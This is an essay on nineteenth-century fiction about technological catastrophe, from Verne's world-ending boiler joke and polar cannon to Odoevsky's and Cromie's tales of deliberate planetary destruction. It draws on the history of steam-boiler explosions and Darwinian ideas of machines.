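# Early fiction about technological catastrophe, from Verne's exploding boiler to Butler's evolving machines

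## Steam power, Darwin and stories of the last human being before 1863

During the nineteenth century, some writers began to imagine that people might ruin themselves, or the whole planet, with things they had made. Two early examples date from 1863. In Jules Verne's first novel, *Five Weeks in a Balloon*, a character jokes that a giant boiler will one day blow up the Earth. In a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer, argued that machines were evolving into humanity's successors. Their readers already knew that boiler explosions were common and deadly, and they knew of Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, published less than four years before. They were also familiar with novels about the death of the last human being, which had been on sale for more than half a century, though in these novels humanity died out because of nature or disease rather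 than machines.

### Boilers and why they burst

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel of water heated by a fire beneath or inside it. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the boilers on American river steamboats, where hot gas from the firebox passed under the shell, then through flues (metal tubes running through the water) and out at the chimney. Steam gathered above the water and pressed on the iron until the engineer let it into the engine. Higher pressure produced more power from a smaller engine but was more dangerous. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip) reports that eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. After 1800, Richard Trevithick and other engineers used pressures above 30. By the mid-1850s, some steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries ran at more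 than 200.

The iron often could not withstand this. Steamboat boilers were made of riveted sheets a quarter of an inch thick or less, and the water covered the flues by only about an inch. If the level dropped, the bare metal grew red-hot and weakened. The pumps that refilled the boiler ran off the engine, so they stopped whenever the boat did, while the fire kept burning. This is why most explosions happened at or near docks (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*). In British mills, the people in charge were just as often to blame. To get more steam, some of them put bricks on the safety valve, the weighted outlet that should lift when the pressure gets too high. One factory inspector knew of a twelve-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers with four storeys of workers above him.

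A small tear in a boiler could destroy a building, more because of the water inside than the steam. Water under pressure stays liquid well above its ordinary boiling point. When the shell splits, the pressure falls and all the hot water begins turning to steam at once, which rips the split wider and throws the pieces outward. The engineer Edward Marten explained this in an 1866 paper, which he later reprinted with his case records (Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*). Of the 1,046 explosions he had listed, on land, rails and water, he could assign no cause to 397. The others divided fairly evenly among worn or corroded plates, excess pressure, bad construction, collapsed tubes and low water.

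Many people could not believe that steam alone did such damage, and supposed that it broke up inside the boiler into explosive gases or had some detonating force of its own. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, tested these ideas with government money, partly by blowing up boilers in a quarry. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts that the tests proved a slow rise in pressure could be just as deadly as a sudden jump, although steamboat men in the West believed that only a sudden jump could burst a boiler. The gas theory also failed its test, but Marten found an English jury still accepting it in 1866.

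Nobody kept a reliable count of deaths from steamboat explosions in America. Thomas Haldeman, a steamboat captain, listed 233 explosions between 1818 and 1848, with 2,563 people killed. A 1993 recount found 2,221 deaths for roughly the same years, while Langlois and colleagues cite an older estimate of some 3,270 lives lost between 1816 and 1848. Accounts of single disasters also differ. The *Moselle* killed 151 people when she blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838, according to one account, while another gives 117 survivors from more than 300 passengers. Seven explosions killed over 700 people in the eight months before Congress passed its second safety law, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The toll then fell. Osborne, summarising a *Scientific American* report for Dickinson College, gives 93 deaths from explosions in the first eleven months of 1860, compared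 with 308 from collisions.

Steamboat travel had been getting safer per mile for decades. Langlois and colleagues calculate 1.15 explosion deaths per million person-miles in 1830, by far the worst year in their series, 0.08 in 1851 and 0.04 in 1860. But few passengers thought about the risk per mile, and they read about disasters like the explosion that destroyed the *Knoxville* at New Orleans in December 1850, which Haldeman watched from his own boat. One of its boilers flew through the cabin of the steamer alongside and landed in the ladies' cabin of another, and its iron safe flew over two boats and hit a third.

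A parliamentary table reprinted by Bartrip lists two explosions and three deaths from British land boilers in the decade from 1800, 104 explosions and 209 deaths in the 1840s, and 248 explosions and 486 deaths in the 1850s. The early figures are almost certainly far too low, and part of the rise reflects better records and more engines, but deaths grew faster than the horsepower in use between about 1840 and 1869. In 1851 an explosion at a Halifax mill killed 10 of the 34 workers and injured 20. In 1854 engineers and mill owners set up an association to inspect its members' boilers. It was probably the first of its kind in Britain, according to the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users' Association Registers of Explosions*.

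Boiler explosions were also a subject for comedy. Early in the century London artists and dealers produced comic prints of exploding steam engines, with clouds of smoke and flying limbs, and Princeton University's *The Inconvenience of a Blow Up* (2012) reproduces one by Charles Williams from 1817. The bursting boiler was a stock joke long before Verne used it. Real explosions never threatened a city, let alone humankind. Wreckage from the *Moselle* landed a quarter of a mile away, on the far bank of the Ohio, and witnesses thought that remarkable. A novelist who wanted a boiler to end the world had to imagine a vastly larger explosion, but the real ones gave him a cause that every reader would accept, a useful machine that killed people by accident.

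One remedy, the Evans Patent Safety Guard, introduced an idea that later mattered to Butler. The guard was "self-acting", a term engineers of the time used for a machine that regulates or runs itself. It used an alloy that melted at a known temperature to warn the engineer when the boiler became unsafe. Its inventor perfected it in 1850, and by 1855 the US Treasury Department had put it on hundreds of steamboats to protect against careless or ignorant men. Bernhardt quotes engineers calling the guards "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances", and describes their complaint that the device took away control of their own machinery. It also worked badly, and the engineers had got rid of it by the early 1860s.

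### Natural selection and machines that make machines

Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared in November 1859, a year after he and Alfred Russel Wallace first presented the theory to a scientific society. Its central idea is natural selection. Living things produce many more young than can survive. The young differ slightly from one another and pass many of these differences on to their own offspring. Any difference that helps its owner to live and breed therefore becomes more common, while less suited forms die out. Over enough generations, this process can turn one species into another without anyone planning it.

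The thought that machines might be alive in some way is older than Darwin's book. In *Coningsby*, an 1844 political novel by Benjamin Disraeli, later prime minister, the young hero tours a large factory in the cotton country around Manchester, full of "the last and the most refined inventions of mechanical genius". Elsewhere, the narrator asks why one should deny that a machine lives, since it breathes, moves and has a voice. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) opens its history of the subject with Disraeli's line "the mystery of mysteries is to view machines making machines". Disraeli adds that the sight fills the mind with "curious, and even awful, speculation", using "awful" in its old sense of awe-inspiring.

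Disraeli does not say what the speculation is. Part of his remark simply described current practice, because by the 1840s engineering works used powered lathes and planing machines to cut parts for other machines. A machine can reproduce by copying itself, or many kinds of machine can produce one another. Only the second form existed in Manchester, and people still drew the plans, fed the engines and fitted the parts together. Disraeli had noticed a likeness to living things but did not develop it.

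Sixteen years later Asa Gray, an American botanist and friend of Darwin, used boats as an everyday example of how selection works in his review of the *Origin* for the *Atlantic Monthly* in July 1860 (Gray, in *Darwin on the Origin of Species*). When an owner fits a new rig or rudder to an old boat, the change corresponds to variation. "If boats could engender," Gray writes, they would pass the changes to their offspring as cattle do. Old boats wear out or sink, and people pick the best sorts for each use and improve them again. In time the first simple boat gives rise to the scow, the skiff and the sloop, while the forms in between fall out of use and become extinct.

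*Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas of self-reproducing machines, calls Gray's harbour analogy perhaps the first published comparison between biological evolution and the evolution of technology. Gray offered it as a hypothetical, with an "if", rather than as a forecast. People alter and choose the vessels at each step, so the process is closer to cattle breeding than to selection in nature. Gray also wanted to reconcile evolution with divine creation. He says that when steam arrives, a sensible builder designs a new vessel instead of bolting an engine onto the old one, and that this might represent a species God created separately. He saw no reason why gradual change and separate creation could not both be at work.

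Gray was not alarmed by the future either. He thought natural selection, with human help, might produce better animals and better people, and only the idea of ape ancestry troubled him. Neither he nor Disraeli connected Disraeli's machines that make machines with Gray's boats that improve by selection, and then asked what would happen to people. A story about machines replacing humanity required both steps.

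### The last human being

Stories about the end of humanity had developed separately, with hardly any machinery in them. Religious versions were ancient, but they described apocalypse, which the historian of ideas distinguishes from extinction in the Hear This Idea interview *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*. In an apocalypse, God ends the world for a reason and souls continue elsewhere, whereas extinction has no purpose, no souls survive it, and the universe carries on without us. People could hardly take extinction seriously until naturalists had concluded from fossils that whole species had vanished before.

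*Le Dernier Homme* ("The Last Man"), an 1805 French prose romance by the former priest Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville, attributes the end of humanity to both natural decline and God's plan. The earth is old, its soil has worn out, and people have almost stopped having children. Omegarus and Syderia are the last couple who can still have a family, but God sends Adam, the first man, to persuade Omegarus to give her up so that the human race can end and the resurrection can begin.

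In Lord Byron's poem "Darkness" (1816), the sun goes out, people burn their houses for light, and the last two survivors of a great city die of horror at the sight of each other's faces. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a plague spreads over the world in the late twenty-first century. No doctor can stop it, and by the year 2100 the narrator, Lionel Verney, believes that he is alone on Earth. Some of Shelley's characters travel by balloon, but no invention causes or cures the disease. When steam does appear in this kind of thinking about catastrophe, it is a means of rescue. Byron once wondered whether people might use it to tear up rocks and hurl mountains at an approaching comet.

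Shelley had already come much closer to a man-made danger in *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818). Victor Frankenstein, a student of science, gives life to a creature assembled from dead bodies, then abandons it. The creature secretly helps a poor family, who drive it out as soon as they see it. From that moment, it says, "I declared everlasting war against the species". Yet it is alone against humanity, and the first thing it destroys is the family's empty cottage. Later it promises Victor that if he makes it a mate, both creatures will go to the wilds of South America and never trouble anyone again.

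Victor agrees and begins the work, but then reconsiders. The female will be able to reason for herself, and she has promised nothing. The two may hate each other, or she may leave her companion and make him angrier than before. Victor's deciding fear is that even if both keep the bargain, they may have children, and a "race of devils" would then spread over the Earth and threaten the survival of the human species. He asks whether he has any right to inflict this curse on all later generations for his own benefit, and he tears the unfinished body apart.

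Victor's argument assumes that the creatures can breed, that their descendants will be hostile, and that human beings could not hold their own against them. The novel gives some support to the third assumption, since the creature is very strong and bears cold better than a man does. The second is more doubtful, because the creature says it turned violent only after people had beaten it and shot at it. The first is the weakest, because Victor is building the female himself and could presumably make her barren, though this never occurs to him. Still, he has seen something that the last-man stories of the period leave out. An inventor's private work can have its worst effect on the whole species, long after the inventor is dead, and the risk comes less from one creature's strength than from its ability to multiply.

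### Six kinds of technological catastrophe

Technological catastrophe is the ruin of humanity or the planet through things people have made, as opposed to God, comets or disease. That excludes the plague in *The Last Man* and includes Victor's race of devils, although they are flesh and not machinery. The nineteenth-century stories, and a few from just after 1900, imagine it in six ways:

- Accident: a single unintended failure of a device destroys the planet or everyone on it.
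- Planned destruction: somebody builds or uses a device in order to bring the ruin about.
- Side effect: machines work as they should, and the damage builds up slowly from their ordinary use.
- Supersession: machines surpass humans and replace them as the dominant beings, with no need for hostility.
- Decline through dependence: people weaken until they can no longer live without their machines, and so cannot give them up.
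- Revolt: machines acquire a will of their own and turn on people.

A story can belong to more than one of these categories. In *Frankenstein*, Victor expects the creature's descendants to be enemies, which is close to revolt. He also expects them to become numerous enough to threaten humanity's place on Earth, which would be a danger even if they bore no grudge.

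## One accident that destroys the planet: Verne's boiler

In Verne's *Five Weeks in a Balloon*, published in Paris in January 1863, three Britons cross Africa from east to west. Dr Samuel Ferguson plans and leads the voyage, Joe is his servant, and Dick Kennedy is a Scottish hunter who never wanted to come. By chapter 16 they have fled the town of Kazeh, in what is now Tanzania, and are drifting over rich green country at sunset as a storm approaches. Joe asks why such barbarous lands should have such beautiful scenery.

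### Three forecasts in one conversation

Ferguson replies that this country may one day be the centre of civilisation. He reasons that peoples use up their soil and then move. Asia fed the human race for about four thousand years, until stones covered the fields. Europe has fed it for two thousand, and he takes crop diseases and poor harvests as signs that Europe is wearing out too. Millions are already leaving for America. America will wear out in turn, when industry has cut down its forests and when fields that gave two harvests a year barely give one. Africa will then be the richest land left. Its new inhabitants will drain the land, gather the scattered waters into one navigable river, and make "more astonishing discoveries than steam and electricity".

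Kennedy thinks an age in which industry swallows everything for its own profit would be very dull, and that people who keep inventing machines will end up "eaten up" by them. He has always imagined that the world will end when "some enormous boiler, heated to three thousand millions of atmospheric pressure", explodes and blows up the globe. Joe adds that the Americans will not be the last to work on that boiler. Ferguson agrees that they are "great boiler-makers", then asks his friends to drop such speculations and enjoy the view, and Kennedy is soon talking about shooting game.

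The French original is slightly grimmer. Men get themselves devoured by their machines, and the boiler explodes, at the same pressure of three billion atmospheres, on "le dernier jour du monde" (the last day of the world), which the translator rendered as "the end of the earth". In the list of topics at the head of the chapter, Verne calls the boiler "La machine de la dernière heure" (the machine of the final hour). The English list has "The Last Machine of all", which sounds more like the last in a series of inventions than the end of the world. William Butcher (2020), in his edition of *Cinq semaines en ballon*, notes that Verne composed these lists carefully and used them for jokes.

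Kennedy combines two predictions. The first is vague, since he does not say whether machines will devour people through overwork, through danger or by taking over their lives. The second names a cause, a boiler explosion that blows up the Earth, and gives a number. Either prediction could come true without the other. Ferguson means his forecast to be cheerful, but it contains a third ending. He expects people to exhaust one continent after another, and he does not say where they will go after Africa.

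The prophecy about the boiler is Kennedy's and should not be taken as Verne's own. Butcher describes Ferguson as a man who looks to the future and Kennedy as one who looks to the past, so the complaint about machinery suits Kennedy. Butcher also observes that Verne keeps speculation in this novel to the travellers' conversation, where it is often countered with a wiser argument. In this exchange, however, Ferguson only concedes the point about the Americans and changes the subject. Readers can tell from the absurd pressure that Kennedy is joking, but nobody explains why he is wrong.

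He makes the joke while hanging under a balloon that could much more plausibly explode. It contains hydrogen, and Ferguson makes it rise by heating the gas with a burner, which warms a metal pipe that runs out of the balloon and back into it. As Butcher notes, hydrogen can explode if it meets the oxygen in the air. A few pages later lightning flashes all round them, and Ferguson remarks that they must cross "a zone of fire" with a balloon full of inflammable gas. They come through unhurt, and Joe calls the storm "a fine sight". Nothing in the chapter suggests that either danger worried Verne, who evidently expected readers to laugh at a boiler ending the world and to enjoy the danger of the balloon.

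### How large the boiler would have to be

Kennedy gives the boiler's pressure but not its size, which can be estimated. The calculation below is this report's own and is meant to be accurate only to an order of magnitude.

To blow up the Earth, an explosion has to push all its pieces so far apart that gravity cannot pull them back together. For a ball of even density, this takes 3GM²/(5R) of energy, where G is the gravitational constant, M is the ball's mass and R is its radius. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms and a radius of about 6.4 million metres, so blowing it up would take roughly 2.2 × 10³² joules.

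Three billion atmospheres is about 3 × 10¹⁴ pascals. The energy in a vessel of compressed gas is roughly its pressure times its volume, so each cubic metre of Kennedy's boiler holds about 3 × 10¹⁴ joules. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 2 × 10³² joules, so the boiler would need a volume of about 7 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres. A spherical boiler that size would be about 1,100 kilometres across, wider than France and about a third as wide as the Moon.

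The pressure is even less realistic than the size. High-pressure steamboats on the Mississippi ran at about 14 atmospheres. Kennedy's figure is more than 200 million times higher, and about 800 times the pressure at the centre of the Earth. Good wrought iron tears apart at a few thousand atmospheres, and thickening the walls helps little once the pressure is far above the strength of the metal. The boiler would burst long before it reached Kennedy's pressure, and would destroy only its surroundings.

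If the builders instead kept to the pressure of a steamboat and made the boiler bigger, it would have to be about 670,000 kilometres across to destroy the Earth, more than fifty times the planet's width. In a real boiler the hot water stores far more energy than the steam, but even allowing for this, the boiler would have to be more than ten times as wide as the Earth.

A simpler objection, which applies at any pressure, is that a boiler can release only the energy its fire has put in. Burning a kilogram of coal gives about 30 million joules, so the stokers would need about 7 × 10²⁴ kilograms of coal to destroy the planet. That is more than the mass of the Earth, even without counting the oxygen needed to burn it.

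A familiar hazard therefore cannot simply be scaled up until it ends the world. A larger boiler can wreck a larger mill, but there isn't enough iron and coal to build and heat one the size of a continent. A real explosion of this kind would need a different source of energy, which is why physicists took a related question seriously in 1946 and calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

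Kennedy's boiler would need much less energy to kill everybody than to break up the planet. The asteroid impact that killed off the dinosaurs released roughly 4 × 10²³ joules, about two billionths of the energy needed to pull the Earth apart. At three billion atmospheres, a boiler less than a mile across would hold that much energy. At the pressure of a steamboat, it would have to be around 800 kilometres across, counting only the steam, so a real steam boiler could not come close to killing everybody.

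### A cannon to move the North Pole

Twenty-six years later, in 1889, Verne published a whole novel about Americans who endanger the world with a huge piece of engineering. Its French title, *Sans dessus dessous*, means roughly "upside down", and it was published in English as *The Purchase of the North Pole* in London and *Topsy-Turvy* in New York. The heroes belong to the Gun Club of Baltimore, a society of artillerymen who fired a manned shell round the Moon in earlier books. Impey Barbicane is the president, Captain Nicholl makes the explosives, and J. T. Maston, who has an iron hook for a hand, does the mathematics.

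The story opens in the 1890s with an advertisement. The United States government will auction everything north of the 84th parallel, about 407,000 square miles that no explorer has reached. A company that will not name its directors wants to buy it, and the newspapers puzzle over a clause that protects the buyer's title even if the globe's geography or climate changes. After the company wins the auction, Barbicane explains that there is coal under the polar ice. He tells the shareholders that the world's mines will run out, suggesting five hundred years, and men in the crowd shout three hundred and then two hundred. Since no ship or sledge can get to the Pole, the company will move the Pole to where the sun can melt the ice.

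The Earth's axis tilts 23°28′ from upright as the planet circles the sun, which causes the seasons. Barbicane means to set the axis upright. Every place would have twelve hours of daylight all year round and a single unchanging season, as on Jupiter, and the old Pole would be about as warm as Trondheim in spring. One newspaper welcomes the prospect of farmers sowing as soon as the harvest is in.

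The recoil of a gun is meant to shift the Earth's axis. A gun fired straight up would have no useful effect. A gun fired horizontally towards the south, from a point near the Equator, pushes the ground northwards, like a cue striking a billiard ball on its side. If the Earth were standing still, the push would set it turning about a new axis. Because it is already spinning, the old and new rotations combine into a single spin about an axis between the two. A harder push moves the axis further.

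Barbicane and Nicholl go secretly to Kilimanjaro, where a sultan supplies ten thousand labourers for 300,000 dollars. They bore a tunnel into the mountain, nearly ninety feet wide and two thousand feet long, and line it with iron to serve as a cannon. They load it with two thousand tons of Nicholl's new explosive, "meli-melonite", and a projectile of 180,000 tons. They plan to fire at midnight on 22 September, the equinox.

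### The asphyxiated and the drowned

The public likes the idea of perpetual spring at first, but then people begin to ask what the shock will do. A commission of fifty experts summons Maston, who refuses to say where his friends are. When the police come for his notebook, he tears out the last page and swallows it. The commission checks the remaining pages, finds no errors in the calculations, and concludes that the axis will move if the gun goes off as planned.

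The main danger is the sea. Because the Earth spins, it bulges at the Equator, which is about 21 kilometres further from the centre than the poles are. If the axis shifted, the Equator would shift too, and the sea would flow towards its new position. In the novel's official notice, the greatest change in sea level is nearly 25,000 feet, with the sea rising in two quarters of the globe and falling in the other two. This is about right, since tilting a 21-kilometre bulge by 23°28′ would move the sea surface by at most eight or nine kilometres, or about 28,000 feet.

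The notice lists what each quarter can expect. The Atlantic will almost empty. Since the air sinks with the water, people in London, Paris, Madrid and New York will breathe as if they stood three miles up, and the air at Melbourne and Adelaide will be too thin to breathe. In the other two quarters the water will rise. It will cover Yakutsk in Siberia to nearly the full 25,000 feet and, to lesser depths, St Petersburg, Moscow, Calcutta, Bangkok, Peking, Hong Kong, Tokyo, southern Africa and the southern part of South America. Verne divides the population of these regions into "the asphyxiated and the drowned".

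Very few people stand to gain. The shareholders hope for coal, but the commission calculates that 9,000 feet of water will cover the old Pole, so their property will be useless unless it is a high plateau. The countries on the Atlantic could annex the dry sea bed. Opponents of the scheme can name only Eskimos, Lapps and Samoyeds as people who would welcome the change of climate, because they have nothing to lose. The government never consulted these peoples before selling the Arctic, although the narrator drily remarks that they surely had some claim to it.

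Verne's satire is sharpest when the authorities try to be fair to the company. According to the notice, the directors have tried to do as little damage as possible by firing south rather than north, since the floods will affect only "the less peopled and wilder countries". Yet the flooded areas listed in the same notice include much of India, China and Japan. The narrator adds that the world might have borne the loss of the Patagonians, the Chinese or even the Argentines, but that the catastrophe touches too many of the great powers. Britain objects that Gibraltar and Malta would turn into mountain tops.

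### Three missing zeros

The gun fires on time, but the Earth does not move. A tornado flattens the province around Kilimanjaro, and the sea rises in the Mozambique Channel and drives ships ashore. The American consul at Zanzibar reports towns and villages "annihilated" and ends his telegram "All well, as usual." People around the world shout with relief and then laugh at the Gun Club, and nobody in the capitals seems to count the Africans the experiment killed.

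Verne sets up the explanation much earlier, in a farcical scene. Maston has just begun his great calculation by writing the Earth's circumference in metres in the corner of his blackboard when Mrs Scorbitt, a rich widow who adores him and pays for everything, telephones. Lightning runs down the wire, knocks Maston over and brings down the board, and the fall rubs out part of the number. He is about to rewrite it when she rings again to ask whether the lightning has hurt him. He reassures her, returns to the board and builds his formula on the incomplete number.

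The truth comes out at the end. In the chapter called *In Which This Story, as Truthful as It Is Improbable, Is Finished*, Maston asks his friends whether the shaft was really 27 metres wide and the projectile really 180 million kilograms, and each "yes" falls on him like a stone. The work at Kilimanjaro was perfect. The mistake was his own. He had used 40,000 metres for the circumference of the Earth instead of 40,000,000, and the three missing zeros had grown to twelve by the end of the calculation. To move the axis as planned, the company would have needed a trillion such guns. (This translation has a slip of its own. It puts the explosive at 2,000 pounds, where the London version has 2,000 tons.)

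A rough calculation, again made for this report, supports the figure of a trillion. In the novel, the projectile travels more than 1,700 miles in its first second. A mass of 180,000 tons leaving the Equator at that speed would change the Earth's spin by about half a trillionth and shift the Pole by about three thousandths of a millimetre. Moving the Pole by 23°28′ would take around 800 billion shots.

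The characters overlook another error. They say that meli-melonite is 5,600 times as strong as gunpowder, but it would have to be about a hundred million times as strong to throw that projectile at that speed. Even one gun of this kind was impossible, so the plan would have failed without the first error too. The short last chapter, meant to make everyone "feel perfectly sure again" according to its title in *Topsy-Turvy*, assures readers that humans cannot change the Earth's motion. This reassurance rests on the size of the planet, since the Gun Club's good sense had protected no one.

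### Verne on industry and Americans

Joe's remark about American boiler-makers repeated an existing national stereotype, and Verne wrote it before he first saw the country in 1867, when he visited New York and Niagara. By then he had invented the Gun Club, and in 1889 he was still making the same joke at greater length. Verne writes that Americans will pay for any project, however bold, and that their dollars flow to the promoters as their rivers flow into the ocean and "are lost" there. He also admires the Gun Club, whose courage and skill are real. Its members want to fire every large machine they see, and they never seem to want money for its own sake.

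The novel satirizes other nations too. In the New York translation, "insatiable England" sends its agents to the auction, but in the London translation the British government regards the sale as a local matter and takes no interest in it. An English publisher may well have wanted to avoid insulting his readers, and those who knew only that version would have thought the satire was aimed more narrowly at Americans than it was.

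Scholars have good grounds for disputing the still-common view of Verne as a cheerful prophet of progress. In a 1996 post to an online forum about Verne, Evans, of DePauw University, describes *Sans dessus dessous* as a "glaring contrast" to the earlier and more famous books. He points out that the heroes of the Moon voyage now want to claim new land and mineral wealth for their country, and carry on despite warnings that they will flood coastal cities and kill millions of people. On this reading, Verne's confidence had faded by the end of the 1880s.

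Butcher gives evidence that Verne's doubts began much earlier. Verne wrote a first version of *Paris au XXe siècle*, about a young poet crushed by a mechanised and money-minded Paris, in 1860, before the balloon novel. His publisher, Jules Hetzel, rejected it in late 1863 or early 1864 as painful and lifeless. Hetzel later altered many of Verne's novels, and he nearly always made him change an ending in which the hero died. He cut the suicide that Verne had planned as the ending of *The Adventures of Captain Hatteras*. Some of the cheerfulness of the famous books therefore came from Hetzel. He died in 1886, three years before the polar novel appeared, but this evidence doesn't prove that his death made it darker.

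The balloon novel supports reading Verne as either an optimist or a pessimist about technology. Butcher calls its hero, Ferguson, an occasional ecologist ahead of his time, and Ferguson does worry about worn-out soil and felled forests. But he also expects Africa to produce wonders, and he trusts his life to an invention that works. The boiler joke shows that Verne could make fun of faith in machinery even in his first published novel, which otherwise depends on that faith. He was not simply an optimist in 1863, but one comic speech by a grumbling hunter is too little evidence to call him a pessimist.

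### Accident and recklessness

Kennedy's boiler is a world-ending accident in its simplest form. A single machine fails, though nobody wants it to, and destroys the globe. Kennedy gives no other details, such as who built the boiler or what it was for.

The polar gun looks similar but is a different kind of danger. The floods would come because the gun had worked, and they would leave large numbers of people alive. The two cases also differ in what a better engineer would change. Stronger plates and an honest inspector might save the world from the boiler. But better arithmetic at Ballistic Cottage, Maston's house, would have shown the company the true size of the task and perhaps, with enough guns, allowed it to drown Asia. Before the shot, nobody in the novel considers that a mistake by Maston could prevent the floods. Nervous people worry that he may have made one, and Mrs Scorbitt pays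 for newspaper articles saying that he never makes mistakes.

The Gun Club is reckless in that it goes ahead knowing it may ruin other people, and "reckless" is a rather mild word here. By September, Maston has heard all the warnings and still regards the work as magnificent. On the evening of the shot, Nicholl asks what they would do if they had to begin again, and Barbicane answers, "We should begin again!" Still, they do not want anyone to drown. Other people's deaths would be a side effect of the club's pursuit of coal and glory, and this separates Barbicane from the villains of Verne's weapon novels, who build devices to threaten or destroy.

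An accident can also be the result of recklessness, if the people who caused it knew the risk beforehand. The British mill managers who put bricks on their safety valves were reckless, but when a boiler exploded it was still an accident, because they had not wanted it to. Kennedy does not say whether his boiler-makers know the risk, though Joe's joke about the Americans suggests that they would not care.

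*The Purchase of the North Pole* also contains a world-ending accident, though only as a speculation. Alcide Pierdeux, a French mining engineer trying to work out what Maston's shot may do, realises that the displaced ocean might pour into the craters of volcanoes. The explosion, he says, could send the whole planet "sky high, or rather sky higher". It would work like Kennedy's boiler, with molten rock heating the seawater until the Earth burst. Neither the directors nor the commission has thought of this danger.

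## Ruin without an accident: planned destruction and industrial damage

Kennedy's boiler bursts and Maston miscalculates, but people can also ruin themselves when every machine works. In some nineteenth-century stories they do it on purpose. In others the ruin is a side effect of what ordinary factories and furnaces give off or use up. Better engineering might have prevented the boiler explosion, but it would only help a deliberate destroyer and would not necessarily make a smoky furnace cleaner.

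### Humanity agrees to blow up the Earth

Prince Vladimir Odoevsky, a Russian writer and music critic, published "The Last Suicide" in 1844 in *Russian Nights*, a book of tales linked by conversations among friends. He presents the story as a chapter by the English economist Thomas Malthus, carried honestly to its conclusion. Malthus had argued in 1798 that unchecked population grows faster than the food supply. Grigorian, in *Vladimir Odoevsky's Russian Nights (1844)*, treats the book as a set of thought experiments inspired by Malthus and the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham.

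In the tale, humanity has multiplied until its cities have merged into one that covers the globe. As an article in The Conversation recounts, people have used up the Earth's resources and wiped out its other species. They come to hate life, and a prophet tells them to end it. RealClearBooks' *The End of Us* (2020) calls him the "Last Messiah". People then use everything they have learned about killing, and pack underground vaults all the way round the Equator with refined saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal, the ingredients of gunpowder. At the appointed hour they join hands, and Odoevsky remarks that the philosophers' old dream of a united human family has come true. A young couple kneel and beg for a delay, because they want to live and love even in misery. The crowd laughs at them, which is the agreed signal, and the planet breaks apart.

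Moynihan (2021), a historian of ideas about extinction, describes Odoevsky's tale as a very early speculation about omnicide, the killing of everyone. That is a better description than another summary, KRAB Archive's *A Science Fiction Fable from The 19th Century*, which makes the ending sound like an accident. It says that humanity lights a fire to relieve overpopulation and then tries in vain to check it. Odoevsky's text does not support this, since only the couple object, and they do so before anything has been lit.

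Gunpowder could not break up the Earth for the same reason that the coal under Kennedy's boiler could not, which is that it releases too little energy per kilogram. A kilogram of gunpowder releases about three million joules, so the amount needed would weigh more than ten times as much as the planet.

The prophet argues that population must outrun food, that misery must therefore grow, and that people should therefore end everything at once. The second claim follows only if people go on having as many children as before. Malthus himself recommended that they marry later, and in many countries birth rates have since fallen as people grew richer. The conclusion fails even if misery does grow, because the couple are as hungry as everybody else and still want to live. Odoevsky surely meant readers to notice this. He wrote the tale to attack the habit of judging life by weighing material gains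 against losses, and to show where he thought it led.

Odoevsky was not opposed to technology. In another of his stories, set in the year 4338, scientists plan to defend the Earth from a comet with ballistic weapons. The Conversation connects the two stories by noting that the power needed to prevent such a catastrophe is also enough to cause one. In "The Last Suicide", everyone already holds that power and nearly everyone agrees to use it, so no guard or government is left to stop them.

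### Atomic energy in the hands of a private society

*Russian Nights* had no English translation until 1965, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Odoevsky, Vladimir*, so Robert Cromie is unlikely to have known it when he wrote *The Crack of Doom* (1895). In his novel, a small private group has the means of destroying the world. The group is the Cui Bono Society, whose members take its Latin name to mean "what is the good of it?" Its leader, the brilliant scientist Herbert Brande, has learned to make gold, which pays for his ship. He has also found a chemical agent that breaks atoms down into ether, the invisible medium that physicists of the time believed filled space and carried light. Arthur Marcel, an idle Englishman with medical training, joins the society because he is attracted to Brande's sister Natalie.

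Brande wants to end suffering. He believes ether is conscious, that it formed atoms by mistake, and that every pleasure brings a greater pain somewhere else. He once thought atoms were indestructible, so he had to accept what he calls "the conservation of suffering". Killing people would not have helped, because their atoms would have gone on to suffer in other forms. Now that he can destroy atoms, he means to return the Earth to ether, and he hopes the rest of the solar system will follow.

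If atoms are not conscious, Brande's argument gives no reason to destroy rocks and oceans as well as people. It also depends on the claim that pain always outweighs pleasure, and he offers little support for this beyond the observation that the rich live off the poor. When Marcel tells Natalie that most people are happy, she asks what difference that makes, but it matters if the reason for destroying people is that they are miserable. No one has consulted the rest of humanity, and even Brande's followers, who have accepted the plan for months, beg him for one more day when he announces that the hour has come. He tells them that he started the process before he began his speech and that even he cannot stop it.

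Cromie took some trouble over the physics. Brande says that one grain of matter, about 65 milligrams, holds enough energy to lift 100,000 tons nearly two miles, and refers Marcel to a textbook on "the physics of the ether". Samuel Tolver Preston had given the same figures in his 1875 book *Physics of the Ether*. He calculated the kinetic energy of a grain travelling at the speed of light, which is ½mc², where m is the mass and c the speed of light. Preston's theory was wrong, since a grain of matter at rest does not contain particles of ether moving at that speed, but his answer was close, at exactly half the energy given by Albert Einstein's 1905 equation, E = mc².

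Brande demonstrates the agent by dropping a pea-sized glass ball into the English Channel. The ball holds a drop of water in one half and the agent in the other. When the agent eats through the wall between them, the drop explodes and sinks a fleet of French fishing boats lying nearby without lights. By Brande's figure, a drop of water would release as much energy as 500 or 600 tons of TNT, enough to sink small boats close to it. He is briefly moved by the fishermen's accidental deaths, then shrugs them off because he was going to kill them before long anyway.

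Atomic energy also removes the fuel shortage that ruled out Kennedy's boiler, since Brande would have to convert less than a billionth of the planet. He still needs a way to make the process spread. He tells his guests that the Channel test is safe because salt water makes the agent powerless, so only the drop inside the ball will explode. But the agent is later supposed to spread through the whole Earth from an island in the Arafura Sea, north of Australia, and Cromie never explains what would carry it through rock or past the oceans.

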